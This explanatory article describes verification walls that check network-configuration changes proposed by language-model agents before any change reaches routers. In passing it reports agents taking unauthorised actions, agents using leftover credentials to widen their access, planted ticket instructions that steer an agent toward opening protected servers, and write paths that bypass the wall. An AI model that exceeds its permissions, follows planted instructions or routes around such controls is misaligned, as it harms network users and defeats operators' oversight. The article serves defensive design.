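# Verification walls for language-model agents that change network configurations

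## What a verification wall is and what it protects

A verification wall is a layer of automatic checks between a language-model agent and the live devices of a computer network. The agent can read the network's state and draft changes to routers, switches and firewalls, but no change reaches a device unless the wall allows it. The wall tests every proposed change against policy, the written rules about who may change what, when, how widely and with whose approval. It also tests the change against invariants, which are properties of the network's behaviour that must hold before, during and after any change. For example, office staff must be able to reach the mail server, and nobody outside finance may be able to reach the payroll database.

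A verification wall mostly protects against two kinds of harm. A wrong line in a router's configuration can cut thousands of people off from a service, or it can expose a system that should stay closed. Exposure is often harder to notice, because people complain when they lose access but rarely when they have too much.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) named the layer in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language models in network operations (NetOps) and in IT operations more widely (AIOps). The survey appeared as a preprint in May 2026, and the journal version is dated February 2027. The idea is older than the name, and the survey cites VeriFlow, an earlier research system that put a verification layer between a network's central controller and its devices to catch faulty rules before they took effect.

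Language-model agents have begun to write network changes. Cisco's *Optimizing NOC Operations Through an Agentic Approach* describes a framework in which such agents cooperate to automate incident handling in network operations centres. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it shows only that companies are building such systems. In the experiments in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), agents configured running routers in a live test network, with one agent per router, each confined to its own device. *NetInspector* (2026) identifies a weakness that forms part of the case for a verification wall. Language models have no lasting representation of a network's actual state, so they approximate it and frequently miss violations that can be found only by tracing the topology.

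### From configuration to packets

A network device follows its configuration, a text that may run to thousands of lines. It sets the addresses of the device's interfaces (the points where links attach), the protocols the device uses to learn routes, and the filters it applies to traffic. A network of two hundred routers has two hundred configurations, often written in several manufacturers' configuration languages, and the network's behaviour depends on all of them together.

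Take a small company network:

```
users                                     payment servers
10.1.0.0/16 --- A --- C1 --- W --- D --- 10.2.5.0/24
                 \                /
                  ------ C2 ------
```

Access router A connects the users, whose addresses are all in 10.1.0.0/16. The number after the slash is how many leading bits the addresses share, so a /16 covers 65,536 addresses (here, everything that begins with 10.1) and a /24 covers 256. Router D connects the payment servers, in 10.2.5.0/24. C1 and C2 are core routers, which carry traffic between other devices, and W is a firewall that inspects all traffic passing through it. Traffic from the users to the payment servers follows the path A–C1–W–D. A spare path, A–C2–D, bypasses W.

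The devices compute the path A–C1–W–D from the routes they exchange, without anyone entering it by hand. D's configuration places 10.2.5.0/24 on one of its interfaces, D announces that range to its neighbours, and they pass the announcement on. Inside one organisation, routers often do this with OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), a protocol in which operators assign each link a cost and every router computes the path with the lowest total cost to each range. Between organisations, they use BGP (Border Gateway Protocol), where the choice of route depends more on each organisation's preferences than on distance. The configuration and the protocols that compute routes from it make up the control plane.

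It produces a forwarding table on each router, which pairs ranges of addresses with the next device on the path. The forwarding tables and the filters together are the data plane, which decides what happens to each packet. When a packet for 10.2.5.9 arrives at A, A finds the most specific range in its table that contains the address, 10.2.5.0/24, and sends the packet to C1. C1 then does a lookup in its own table. An operator can also write a next hop into a router by hand, which creates a static route. A router normally prefers a static route to a route it learned through OSPF for the same range.

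Filters come on top of this. An access list is an ordered list of permit and deny rules, and the first rule that matches a packet settles the packet's fate. The interface on D that faces the payment servers has this list, given in plain words instead of a manufacturer's syntax:

```
1  permit TCP port 443 from 10.1.7.10
2  deny everything else to 10.2.5.0/24
3  permit the rest
```

Port 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A packet from 10.1.7.10 to a payment server on that port matches line 1 and goes through. The same packet from 10.1.7.11 does not match line 1, so D checks line 2 and drops it. Line 3 affects only packets to destinations outside the payment range. Reordering the three lines can change which packets the filter lets through.

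### Why a small edit can have distant effects

Suppose an engineer attaching a test network to router A types 10.2.5.0/25 instead of 10.3.5.0/25, and A announces the mistyped range, which covers the lower half of the payment servers' addresses. Every router that hears the announcement now prefers it for those addresses, because a /25 is more specific than D's /24. C1 and C2 send packets for those addresses towards A, where there are no payment servers, and D does the same with any that reach it. The configurations of C1, C2, W and D have not changed, and a reviewer who opened any of them would find nothing wrong.

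Real networks fail in the same way on a larger scale. Bilal and colleagues cite empirical work on BGP in which minor policy errors in one place spread and affected the whole system. They also cite studies of operational failures whose causes were mostly simple, such as a broken component, a misconfiguration, or a side effect of another change. Such causes look obvious afterwards but are hard to predict without systematic testing.

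The survey describes a network at three levels: what the operators want, expressed in policies and change requests; the device configurations; and what the devices do, in forwarding tables and live connections between routers. Trouble often starts where the levels disagree. Reading a change is a weak test of it partly because the reviewer sees lines in a configuration, while users get whatever the forwarding tables produce. In the example of the mistyped range, the damage appears only in the forwarding tables of routers that nobody edited. A wall therefore has to work out how the network would behave after a change, not just check that the new lines are well formed.

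### What a network agent does

An agent here is a language model that works in several steps and calls tools to read state, draft changes or act. Unlike ordinary network automation, which runs a fixed script for a repetitive task, an agent chooses its next step based on what the last one returned. Bilal and colleagues break the work into a loop: gather evidence from measurements and routing state, form a hypothesis about what is wrong or needed, propose a change, and validate it before it goes out.

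The survey classifies agents by authority, meaning how much of this loop they may carry out, rather than by the underlying model. A "copilot" searches and summarises, while an "analyst" runs diagnostic queries and ranks likely causes. A mistake by either wastes time or misleads an engineer. A "planner–executor" drafts changes and may apply some of them, within limits, and a "closed-loop" controller acts continuously within a narrow set of permitted actions. The survey treats checks and rollback (a return to the last configuration known to work) as compulsory for any agent with a tool that alters a device. It presents the claim that risk rises with authority as its own qualitative judgement, though the opposite would be surprising.

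Suppose an agent that manages the company network is asked to "let the monitoring host 10.1.7.20 reach the payment servers on port 443". A competent agent would look up where the host and the servers attach to the network, trace the path between them, read the access list on D, and find that line 2 drops the traffic. Then it would propose a diff.

A diff is the exact set of lines that a change would add to, remove from or replace in device configurations. Engineers usually write it with a plus sign before each new line and a minus sign before each line to delete:

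```
router D, server-facing interface
   permit TCP port 443 from 10.1.7.10
   deny everything else to 10.2.5.0/24
 + permit TCP port 443 from 10.1.7.20
   permit the rest
```

The agent's diff only describes a change to D. A separate program, the executor, applies the change later if the wall allows it. Bilal and colleagues want each diff to come with its preconditions and the steps for undoing it. The format matters because a program can parse a diff, compute its consequences and repeat the same test later, which it cannot do with an instruction such as "open up D for monitoring".

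In the blog post *Why LLM-based Agents Matter for Network Operations and AIOps*, the survey's first author, writing as mbilal84, notes that some actions are safe to suggest but unsafe to execute at a given moment, for instance when the agent's evidence is stale or incomplete. A poor suggestion that is never executed takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

In the example the agent makes four proposals, one after another. Each is a diff against the original configurations, so none of them builds on the one before:

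1. On D, a permit line for 10.1.7.20 on port 443, placed below the deny line (the diff printed above).
2. On D, a permit line for all of 10.1.0.0/16, placed at the top of the access list.
3. On D, a permit line for 10.1.7.20 on port 443 at the top of the access list and, on A, a static route that sends traffic for the payment servers via C2.
4. On D, the permit line for 10.1.7.20 on port 443 at the top of the access list, and nothing else.

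All four are short and have ordinary syntax, and an agent could write a fluent justification for any of them. The wall has to sort them by what they would do to the network.

### The gate function

A wall consists of one or more gates. A gate is a single check that returns allow or deny for a proposed write. Bilal and colleagues define it as a function of four arguments:

g(a, E, Π, I) → {allow, deny}

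- **a** is the action, the write that the agent wants to make. Usually this is a diff together with a plan for rolling it out.
- **E** is the evidence trace, an ordered record of every tool call the agent made, with its parameters, and of the output that came back. For the request above it would include the agent's query for D's access list and the three lines that D returned.
- **Π** (the Greek capital pi) is the policy. One rule might let the agent edit access lists on D but no routes on A, or might require a named person's approval for anything that touches the payment range.
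- **I** is the set of invariants, for example that user traffic to the payment servers always crosses the firewall.

The answer has only two values. There is no "allow with reservations", and a human approval enters as one more condition that a write must meet. Later in the survey the authors open the function up and show what has to be true for the answer to be allow. If x is the present state of the network and x ⊕ a is the state it would have after the action, then g returns allow only when

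Π(a) = 1 and I(x ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(E) = 1.

The gate allows a change only if the policy permits the action, the invariants would still hold in the network after the change, and the evidence is consistent and has a known origin. Bilal and colleagues stress that the invariants depend on the state of the network and not on the evidence trace, so an agent with an impeccable record of what it read may still propose a diff that violates one. The gate also denies a harmless diff if nobody can trace the evidence behind it.

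E also lets an engineer reconstruct later why the agent proposed a change and why a gate let it through. mbilal84 warns against giving confident automation access to critical systems without such a record.

The agent's reasoning is deliberately left out of the four arguments, except where it produced tool calls that appear in the trace. Someone might plant an instruction in a support ticket that the agent reads, and the agent might treat it as legitimate and propose opening the payment range. The wall tests the resulting diff against the invariants in the same way whether the diff came from a manipulated agent, a confused one or a tired human.

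### What an "allow" guarantees

Bilal and colleagues show that a sequence of writes of any length satisfies the policy and the invariants under two assumptions. The first is that no write can avoid the gate. The second is that the gate is sound, meaning that whenever it returns allow, the action satisfies the policy and the invariants as the checker represents them. The proof is a short induction. Each write passed the gate, so each write satisfies the properties, and therefore the whole sequence does.

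This is close to true by definition, and the survey does not present it as a deep result. It is useful because it names two things that engineers then have to build. It omits changes to x that happen between two writes, such as when a cable fails or an engineer logs in to a router and changes it by hand. After such a change, the next check is only as accurate as its data on the new x.

A sound gate guarantees only the properties in its model, so a change that passes can still be incorrect in other ways.

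- **Unmodelled state.** The checker may represent routes and access lists but not the memory that D has left for filter rules. A diff could then pass every test and fail to fit.
- **Stale evidence.** The agent reads D's access list at nine o'clock, a colleague edits the list at five past, and the gate judges the diff against a list that no longer exists.
- **Checker defects.** The checker is software, and it may interpret a manufacturer's command differently from the device itself.
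- **Actuator failure.** The actuator is whatever carries the change out, including the device. The connection to D might drop after the first of two lines has gone in.

A wall can fail by false acceptance, when it allows a harmful change, or by false refusal, when it denies a harmless one. Soundness rules out false acceptance inside the model but places no bound on false refusal, so a gate that denied every write would be sound but useless. Operators who meet too many refusals have a strong motive to find a way around the wall, and if they do, the first assumption no longer holds either.

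The gate function is a specification, then, and not a report on a working system. Bilal and colleagues describe their step-by-step procedure for agents and gates as a norm that none of the studies they reviewed had implemented and evaluated. Most of the parts exist separately, though, some of them with long records in ordinary network operations. For a single proposed change, they come in this order:

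1. Receive the diff from an agent that has no means of writing to devices itself.
2. Test the diff against the policy.
3. Take a snapshot (a copy of configurations and state at one moment), compute how the network would behave with the diff in place, and test the invariants on the result.
4. Confirm that the snapshot and the model still match the real devices.
5. If a check fails, return the reason to the agent, ideally with a specific packet or route that breaks an invariant, and wait for a new diff.
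6. Apply, refuse or ask a person.
7. Write the change to the devices in stages, keep testing the invariants, and roll back if one of them fails.

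## Separate the agent from write access

The guarantee behind an "allow" holds only if every write goes through the gate. Telling the agent in its prompt to "submit every change for checking" makes direct writes less likely but cannot prevent them, because an agent that holds a router's password can still log in and change the configuration.

Agents sometimes act outside their assigned scope. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. It is an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, whose own tally is above 80. These cases don't show how often an agent that manages routers would do the same, but they are enough to rule out a design whose safety depends on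 the agent's restraint. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that on 16 October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advised organisations that train or evaluate such agents to expect them to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A network team can apply that advice by making sure that nothing on the network accepts a direct write from the agent.

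### Read, propose and execute

Bilal and colleagues divide an agent's tools into three sets:

T = T_read ∪ T_propose ∪ T_execute

Read tools fetch evidence, such as the access list on D. Propose tools produce a hypothesis, a plan or a diff. Execute tools change an operational system. In the survey's terms, an agent moves from advice to operational autonomy when T_execute, its set of execute tools, is no longer empty.

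A tool's set depends on everything it can do, not on its name. A "show access list" tool that opens a general command session on D is an execute tool, because that session also accepts configuration commands. Bilal and colleagues therefore want tools with fixed argument types and a limited scope, and they advise against broad shell access as the default. Even a read tool needs limits, because some diagnostic commands put a heavy load on a router's processor.

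Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, using different terms. The agent produces a "proposal artifact" that a person or a program can inspect. It does not have "commit authority", the right to approve a proposal for the live network, and the operator's established controllers and management systems apply the change. They conclude that the available evidence does not yet support giving agents direct, end-to-end authority over operational networks.

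Confucius, a system cited by Zhang and colleagues, is evidence that agents can still do useful work when they are separated from write access. It has a reported two years in production and more than 60 applications. It turns an operator's request into a graph of existing procedures and tools, and it validates the workflow before any step that may change the network. Its record doesn't show whether the separation would hold against an agent that tries to get around it.

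### The typed diff

The only thing that crosses from the agent to the wall is the diff. If the agent writes it as free text, the wall has to guess what some of it means. In a typed diff every field has a name and a permitted kind of value. The fourth proposal for the company network, the one that adds a single permit line at the top of D's access list, could look like this:

```
device      D
list        server-facing
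operation   insert at position 1
rule        permit TCP port 443 from 10.1.7.20
requires    3 entries in the list; entry 2 is the deny rule
undo        delete the inserted entry
```

The "requires" field guards against a colleague editing the list after the agent has read it. The executor compares the field with the list on D just before it writes and stops if they differ.

One way to get such a diff is to have the model write YANG, a standard language for describing the structure of configuration data, and leave the manufacturer's syntax to a compiler. Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025), in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, built a prototype that does this. A program can check the model's output against the YANG schema for missing fields, wrong data types and values out of range. A deterministic compiler then produces the lines for each manufacturer. This avoids some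 translation errors. For example, when an operator asks for a path that uses links of certain groups, Juniper's "include" setting accepts a link that belongs to any of the groups, while Cisco's bit masks require all of them. A model that translated line by line could easily change the meaning.

However, a schema contains no information about the actual network. The mistyped range 10.2.5.0/25, which drew the payment servers' traffic to the wrong router, is a valid value for an address field. The compiler can also introduce errors, so the wall should test the compiled lines, which the device will run, as well as the YANG source.

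### One request from ticket to router

Suppose someone files a ticket to let the monitoring host 10.1.7.20 reach the payment servers on port 443. Here is one way to handle the ticket without giving the agent write access.

The ticket system sends the text of the request to the agent and separately sends the requester's identity, taken from its own login records, to the wall. A claim in the ticket that the head of security has approved the change therefore does not affect what the policy permits.

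The agent then looks for the cause. It has no account on any router, so it sends queries to a read gateway, a small program with read-only accounts. The gateway fetches D's access list, removes passwords and keys, and returns the rest. Bilal and colleagues want this removal to happen before the model sees the data, because filtering the model's answers afterwards would be too late. The gateway also records every query and reply. This record is the evidence trace, and it is more reliable than one the agent compiles about itself because the agent cannot leave anything out.

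After the agent finds the deny rule, it submits the typed diff. It can see the status of its proposals but cannot edit them after submission. A correction is a new proposal and goes through every check again.

The wall's inputs are the diff, the trace, the policy, the invariants and a snapshot that it collected through its own read-only account. It returns allow or deny, and it cannot write to D either. If it allows the change, it signs the exact lines together with an expiry time.

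Only the executor holds an account that can change D. It accepts only a signed diff, and it applies the lines after checking that they match the signature and that the approval has not expired. The executor runs no language model and never reads tickets, logs or the agent's explanation, so text that misleads the agent cannot reach the credentials. The agent learns the outcome by querying the read gateway again.

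Separating the agent from write access means a team has to run and patch several small programs instead of one script, and an outage of the executor blocks urgent repairs. Most teams will want an emergency account for people. They should keep its password where no agent can read it, and treat the wall's snapshot as out of date after every use of the account.

### Permissions on the device

The device should enforce the split too, in case something reaches it by another route. NETCONF is a standard protocol through which programs read and change device configurations, and a document called RFC 8341 defines its access control model, NACM. Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, apply it to agents. Each agent is a separate user, which may belong to groups. Rules permit or deny operations (create, read, update, delete, execute)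 on particular content. In the arrangement above, the accounts on the routers belong to the gateway and the executor instead of the agent, and the rules in plain words might be:

```
router D
   read-gateway      may read the configuration; may change nothing
   change-executor   may read the configuration; may change the server-facing access list
router A
   read-gateway      may read the configuration; may change nothing
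   change-executor   may read the configuration; may change nothing
```

These rules stop one of the agent's four proposals, the static route on A that would send payment traffic around the firewall. The other three each add a line to the same list on D. D would accept all three, including the one that opens the payment servers to 65,536 addresses, because access control limits who may change each part of a configuration without checking what the change would do.

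A's refusal might also come after the executor had added the line on D. The policy gate therefore needs the same limit, so that the wall denies the whole diff before any of it reaches a device. The rules on the device cover writes that bypass the gate.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper, opened a NIST project on agent identity that drew more than 600 responses. NIST published ten design tenets on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should also stay separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do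 not fully meet every tenet.

An executor should check permission when it applies a change, as well as when the job enters the queue. Otherwise, a queued change can run after the agent's temporary access has expired. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion piece for broadband operators, Tsipursky proposes credentials that expire with the maintenance window and points out that stopping the visible interface does little if a queued change can still run.

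### Four levels of authority

Not every agent needs the full apparatus. Bilal and colleagues attach a contract to each of their four levels of autonomy, made up of the permitted tools, the evidence the agent must produce, the gates, the duties for rollout and audit, and the budgets. The first three parts are these:

| Level | Tools | Required evidence | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (read-only) | Search, retrieval, summaries, suggested queries | Observations with their sources and, where available, their age | Removal of secrets, rules on sources, mandatory citations, rate limits |
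| Analyst (read-mostly) | Also diagnostic tools, such as dependency models and telemetry queries | Evidence trace, competing hypotheses, checks for contradictions | Citations to tool output, stop rules, escalation, no unsupervised writes |
| Planner–executor (write-limited) | Also tools that draft diffs, and execute tools for approved safe actions | Trace, diff, preconditions, risk estimate, evidence that rollback will work | Policy and invariant checks, least privilege, rollback |
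| Closed loop | Continuous reading, and execution within a narrow range of actions | Continuous trace, trigger condition, evidence of recovery | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback, continuous monitoring, periodic audits |

The gates for the copilot and the analyst mostly limit what the model may see and check whether its claims have sources, while the gates for the other two control effects on the network.

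Behind a verification wall, the agent's execute tool should only submit a diff to a separate executor, even though the name "planner–executor" suggests one program that does both jobs.

The level depends on the task rather than the model. The same agent might act in a closed loop when resetting ports in a test laboratory, but only as an analyst for anything near the payment servers. Bilal and colleagues recommend broad read access, narrow write access, and closed loops only for low-impact actions that a verifier can check well.

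There is less evidence for agents with more authority. Of the 13 operational systems in the survey, one is a copilot, seven are analysts and five are planner–executors. None demonstrates broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. Four of the five planner–executors carried out limited actions in a testbed, sandbox or similar environment, but no study tested proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback as one chain. The gates for the two write levels therefore come from older network practice and the authors' own reasoning.

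### The planner–executor algorithm

Bilal and colleagues also give a procedure that an agent with write tools should follow. It works within four budgets. Three of them are running totals over the tool calls τ₁ to τₙ:

Σ c(τᵢ) ≤ B_tool,  Σ ℓᵢ ≤ B_tok,  Σ Δtᵢ ≤ B_time

Here c is the cost of a call, ℓ the amount of text the model consumes at that step, and Δt the time that passes. The fourth limits the risk of a write a, given the trace E:

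Pr(V(a, E) = 1) ≤ B_risk

V equals 1 if the write would violate the policy or an invariant. A program can count calls and seconds, but it has to estimate the probability that V equals 1. According to the survey, the estimate should come from a declared set of incidents and an independent judge of violations, so a number the model generates about its own proposal does not qualify.

The procedure takes an incident or request as its input and runs like this:

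1. Start with an empty evidence trace, no hypotheses and all counters at zero.
2. Test the stop rules. If one applies, hand the case to a person or roll back, and attach the trace.
3. Let the model write a plan, which is a list of tool calls with their arguments.
4. Check the plan against the policy. If it fails, hand the case over.
5. Take the next call in the plan. If its tool is not among those permitted at this level, deny it and hand over.
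6. Update the counters. If they exceed a budget, stop and hand over.
7. If the call is a write, run the gate check. On a denial, reject the action, suggest safer alternatives and hand over.
8. Make the call, add it and its output to the trace, and revise the hypotheses. Go back to step 5, or to step 2 when the plan is finished.
9. Once the case is resolved, return the diagnosis, the next safe actions and the trace.

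The stop rules apply when the budget runs out, evidence is missing, a gate fails, the agent repeatedly gets contradictory observations, it cannot resolve an ambiguity, or a request is beyond its level. With a budget of 12 calls, the monitoring ticket might use four to find the deny rule and one to submit the diff. An agent still querying routers after 12 calls would have to stop, and an engineer would receive its trace.

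Bilal and colleagues call this proposed, untested design "normative pseudocode". They don't specify what happens when two agents work at once, a tool fails halfway, or a retry applies the same change twice. They also warn that the loop may never end. If the model returns an empty plan, steps 5 to 8 never run, no counter changes, and the procedure keeps returning to step 2 forever unless a limit on retries or elapsed time stops it.

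The pseudocode has two more gaps. First, it lists the required evidence as an input but never uses it. The test for missing evidence belongs just before a write, because a stop rule at step 2 would halt every run immediately, while the trace is still empty. The second gap matters more for the wall, because the same loop plans, runs the gate check and makes the write call. If one process does all of this, it must hold the credentials, and a bug or a manipulated plan could skip step 7. The gate check and the write have to run in the wall and the executor, where the planning process cannot reach them.

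### The IETF research draft

The framework by Cui and colleagues is an Internet-Draft from July 2026, a working document for discussion in a research group on network management. It is not a standard, and it expires in January 2027.

A request passes through their modules roughly in this order. A management module creates an agent for one task and binds it to an objective, a set of permissions and a session number for the audit log. A telemetry module adds field descriptions from YANG models and manuals to the raw device data, because a general model might misread the data without them. A retrieval module finds relevant documents and records which versions it used. The agent then returns a configuration with a confidence score. A syntax module checks the configuration against the YANG schema, and an access control module applies the NACM rules. If either check fails, a feedback module returns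 the reason to the agent. A configuration that passes both goes to an operator, who approves, modifies, rejects or defers it, and the existing management system deploys what the operator approves.

Up to the access check, the design by Cui and colleagues closely matches the wall. The main difference is that their draft does not require computing how the network would behave. It includes a verifier such as Batfish as a tool the agent may call, and it lists simulation as a possible safeguard. The proposal to admit all 65,536 user addresses has valid syntax and touches only a list that the agent may change, so only the operator could stop it. The draft gives human approval the final authority over high-impact changes. A wall can keep that approval and still deny the change without relying on a person to notice the problem.

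Unchecked changes can also get through when the operator modifies a configuration. Cui and colleagues record the modified version in the audit log but do not rerun the syntax and access checks on it. Operators can mistype addresses too, so in a verification wall their edit counts as a new diff and must be checked too.

The data models in the draft's appendix omit some of what its text describes. They store the configuration as a plain string, so they have no separate configuration fields for a program to check. The list of operator actions omits "defer", and the audit record has no field for the risk level that the text requires. These gaps are easy to fix in an early draft, but a team that copied the models unchanged would lose the advantages of a typed diff.

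### Write paths that avoid the wall

A wall with sound gates fails completely if the agent can change configurations another way. The other route is usually something set up earlier for convenience. For example, an engineer gives the agent a shell for running diagnostics. A central controller holds its own credentials for every switch, and the agent is allowed to call its interface to check status. A deployment pipeline pushes every commit to the configuration repository, and the agent can commit there. Write access to the files that hold the policy and the invariants also lets the agent bypass the wall indirectly, because it could change the rules and then submit a diff that passes.

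Shared automation accounts are a problem because an agent that uses the backup scripts' account inherits all their permissions, and the router's log cannot show whether the agent or a script made a change. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, an article on NIST's August 2026 guidance, reports that the agency listed credential sharing, static tokens and overly broad access among the poor practices that early agent deployments are repeating. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes another danger in the same guidance, that an agent may find credentials left in its environment and use them to widen its permissions. A password in an old script therefore counts as a write path, even if nobody told the agent about it.

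It works better to search for such paths from the device end, by listing every account on D that can change the configuration and every machine that can reach D's management port. A list of the agent's tools would show only the access its builders intended. After the clean-up, the account list should contain only the executor and the emergency account, and the port should accept connections only from the read gateway, the wall's collector, the executor and the workstation for emergencies. Controllers need the same checks and clean-up, with the executor as their only client that can write.

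### Untrusted text and falsified telemetry

Closing the other paths does not make the agent's proposals trustworthy. The agent reads tickets, logs and manufacturers' documents, any of which may contain a planted instruction. An agent that follows one becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them.

Bilal and colleagues classify an agent's sources by how far it may rely on them. Policy files and signed configuration baselines are authoritative. Runbooks (written operating procedures) and reports on past incidents are advisory. Chat logs, outside documents and log lines that users can influence are untrusted. The agent may use untrusted sources to form a hypothesis, but must not make a write based on them without independent checks. The survey classifies tickets as advisory in one place and untrusted in another.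 "Untrusted" suits the body of a ticket better because anyone might have written it, but the record of who opened the ticket can come from the login system.

Marking outside text as data in the prompt helps, but the survey describes defences that rely on the prompt alone as fragile. The existing separation from write access is sturdier because an agent without credentials can only submit a diff to the wall. Planted text could still make the agent refuse all work or flood the wall with proposals, so the system needs quotas and a limit on refusals. It could also steer the agent towards a bad change that no policy rule or invariant covers.

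Falsified telemetry is harder to handle because it corrupts the evidence. Suppose a compromised C1 reports that its link to the firewall W is down. An agent that relies on this report would seem to have good reason to send payment traffic through C2, bypassing the firewall. The survey's remedy is to compare independent signals, such as metrics, traces and logs, and to require confirmation or reduce the agent's authority when they differ by more than a set threshold. In this case, W's counters would show packets still arriving from C1. Agreement between signals is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two readings that pass through the same faulty collector will match and both be wrong.

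The wall would still deny the detour as long as its snapshot is accurate. A snapshot taken from the agent's trace would include the false report, so the wall has to read the devices itself and compare C1's report with those from A and W on the same links.

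## Write down the policy and the invariants

A gate can enforce only rules that a program can evaluate, so engineers have to turn an instruction like "be careful with the payment servers" into precise statements, some for the policy and some for the invariants.

A policy rule concerns the change itself, such as "The agent may edit only one device at a time." A program can test it by reading the diff and a few records, without working out where any packet would go. An invariant concerns the resulting network, such as "Traffic from the users to the payment servers always crosses the firewall." A cut cable can break that invariant even when nobody changes the configuration.

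A policy rule is a weak substitute for an invariant. Suppose an engineer wants to protect the firewall inspection and writes a policy rule that bans static routes on A. The ban stops the agent's third proposal, which sends payment traffic through C2, but it doesn't stop a diff that raises the OSPF cost of the link from A to C1, even though that moves the same traffic to the same spare path. The invariant covers both because it describes the outcome. Invariants can't replace the policy either, since a correct change made without permission at the busiest hour of the day may break none of them.

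### Policy as code

Policy as code means keeping the rules in a file that a program evaluates, with a history of every edit, instead of in a manual that people interpret. For the agent on the company network, the file might look like this:

```
allowed_targets = { D/server-facing }
max_devices     = 1
change_window   = 22:00 to 02:00
needs_approval  = { add permit line, remove deny line }

allow(diff) if
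    every target of the diff is in allowed_targets
    and the diff edits at most max_devices
    and the wall's clock is inside change_window
    and (the diff does nothing in needs_approval
         or the payments team has approved this exact diff)
```

The third proposal fails both because it edits A and because it edits two devices. The other three all need the payments team's approval. Neither the policy nor the permissions on D can distinguish between these three, so the invariants have to.

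The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a compiler that turns written policies into gates, separates preconditions from prohibitions for this reason. If the approval system is down, the precondition "Allow only if the payments team has approved" denies the diff, while the prohibition "Deny if the payments team has objected" lets it through because no objection is on record. Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions wherever a clause concerns confirmation or authorisation. Their gate also takes facts only from tool results and what the user wrote, not from the agent's own claims. The wall can likewise read the time from its own clock and approvals from the approval system.

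### Four properties of a packet's path

Authors sometimes use the same name for different invariants. *Sample-Efficient Misconfiguration Classification for Network Resilience in Wireless Communications* (2026) uses "reachability" to mean that traffic for a destination that passes through one router also passes through a second, which is closer to what other authors call waypointing. A team therefore has to define its terms before writing rules with them.

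A packet class is a set of packets described by their headers, such as all packets from 10.1.7.20 to 10.2.5.0/24 on TCP port 443. A path is the list of devices that a packet visits. It ends in delivery, when the last router puts the packet on the link its destination is attached to, or in a drop, or it never ends. A class can have several paths because routers may spread traffic over routes with equal metrics and filters may treat packets in the class differently.

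| Property | Condition on the paths of a class |
|---|---|
| Reachability of a destination | Every path ends in delivery there |
| Isolation from a destination | No path ends in delivery there |
| Waypointing through a device | Every path that ends in delivery includes the device |
| Loop freedom | No path returns to a device it has already visited |

In the current network, the class of all user traffic to the payment servers is neither reachable nor isolated, because D lets through some packets from 10.1.7.10 and drops all packets from other users. Each rule has to name a class narrow enough to be entirely reachable or entirely isolated.

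A loop appears if, for example, C1 has a static route that sends payment traffic back to A while A still sends it to C1. The packets go back and forth until a counter in their headers reaches zero. Some networks deliberately send a packet through a router, out to a firewall and back through the same router, so their definition of a loop has to compare interfaces as well as devices.

### Link failures, leaked routes and management access

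A network can satisfy all four properties and then violate one when a cable breaks. To require that a property still hold after any single link between routers fails, engineers check it with all links working and then with each of those links removed in turn.

On the company network, this exposes a conflict between reachability and the waypoint property. If the link from A to C1 fails, OSPF moves the payment traffic to A–C2–D. Approved users still reach the servers, but nothing inspects their traffic. If an engineer made C2 drop payment traffic, the waypoint property would survive the failure but reachability would not. No configuration can preserve both with these cables, because the only path that avoids C1 also avoids W. The company has to choose between an outage and uninspected traffic, or pay for another link. The examples below apply the rules with all links working.

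A BGP route leak is a control-plane problem in which an organisation announces a route to a neighbour that should not receive it. For example, a company with two internet providers might announce to one provider the routes it learned from the other, and traffic between the providers could then flow through the company's own links. The invariant is that every route the company announces to an outside neighbour must be on the list of allowed routes for that neighbour.

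Preserved management access is a reachability rule for packets from the executor and the emergency workstation to each device's management port. It deserves its own line because the executor can usually undo a diff that breaks something else, but a diff that breaks this rule may leave the executor with no connection through which to undo anything, in which case somebody has to drive to the router. An isolation rule belongs beside it to keep unauthorized machines from gaining access to the port.

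### The rules for the payment servers

The request to let the monitoring host reach the payment servers leads to three rules:

```
approved = { 10.1.7.10, 10.1.7.20 }

reach     10.1.7.20 -> 10.2.5.0/24, TCP port 443
isolate   10.1.0.0/16 except approved -> 10.2.5.0/24, all traffic
waypoint  10.1.0.0/16 -> 10.2.5.0/24, through W
```

Each of the agent's three faulty proposals breaks a different rule. The permit line below the deny line breaks the reach rule because it leaves 10.1.7.20 cut off. The line permitting all of 10.1.0.0/16 breaks the isolation rule, and the static route via C2 breaks the waypoint rule. The fourth proposal, a single permit line at the top of the list, satisfies all three rules.

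The reach rule starts as the ticket's goal and becomes an invariant once the change is live. Until then the rule is false, so the wall should apply it only to diffs for that ticket. Otherwise the wall would deny every unrelated change for failing to connect the monitoring host. Afterward, the wall should apply the rule to every diff to protect the host's access.

### Rules from engineers and from working configurations

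Engineers are the best source of rules because they can find out why an access exists, but they rarely start with a complete list. Kheradmand (2020) observes in *Automatic Inference of High-Level Network Intents by Mining Forwarding Patterns* that formal specifications of a network's intended behaviour are seldom available and often unknown to anyone.

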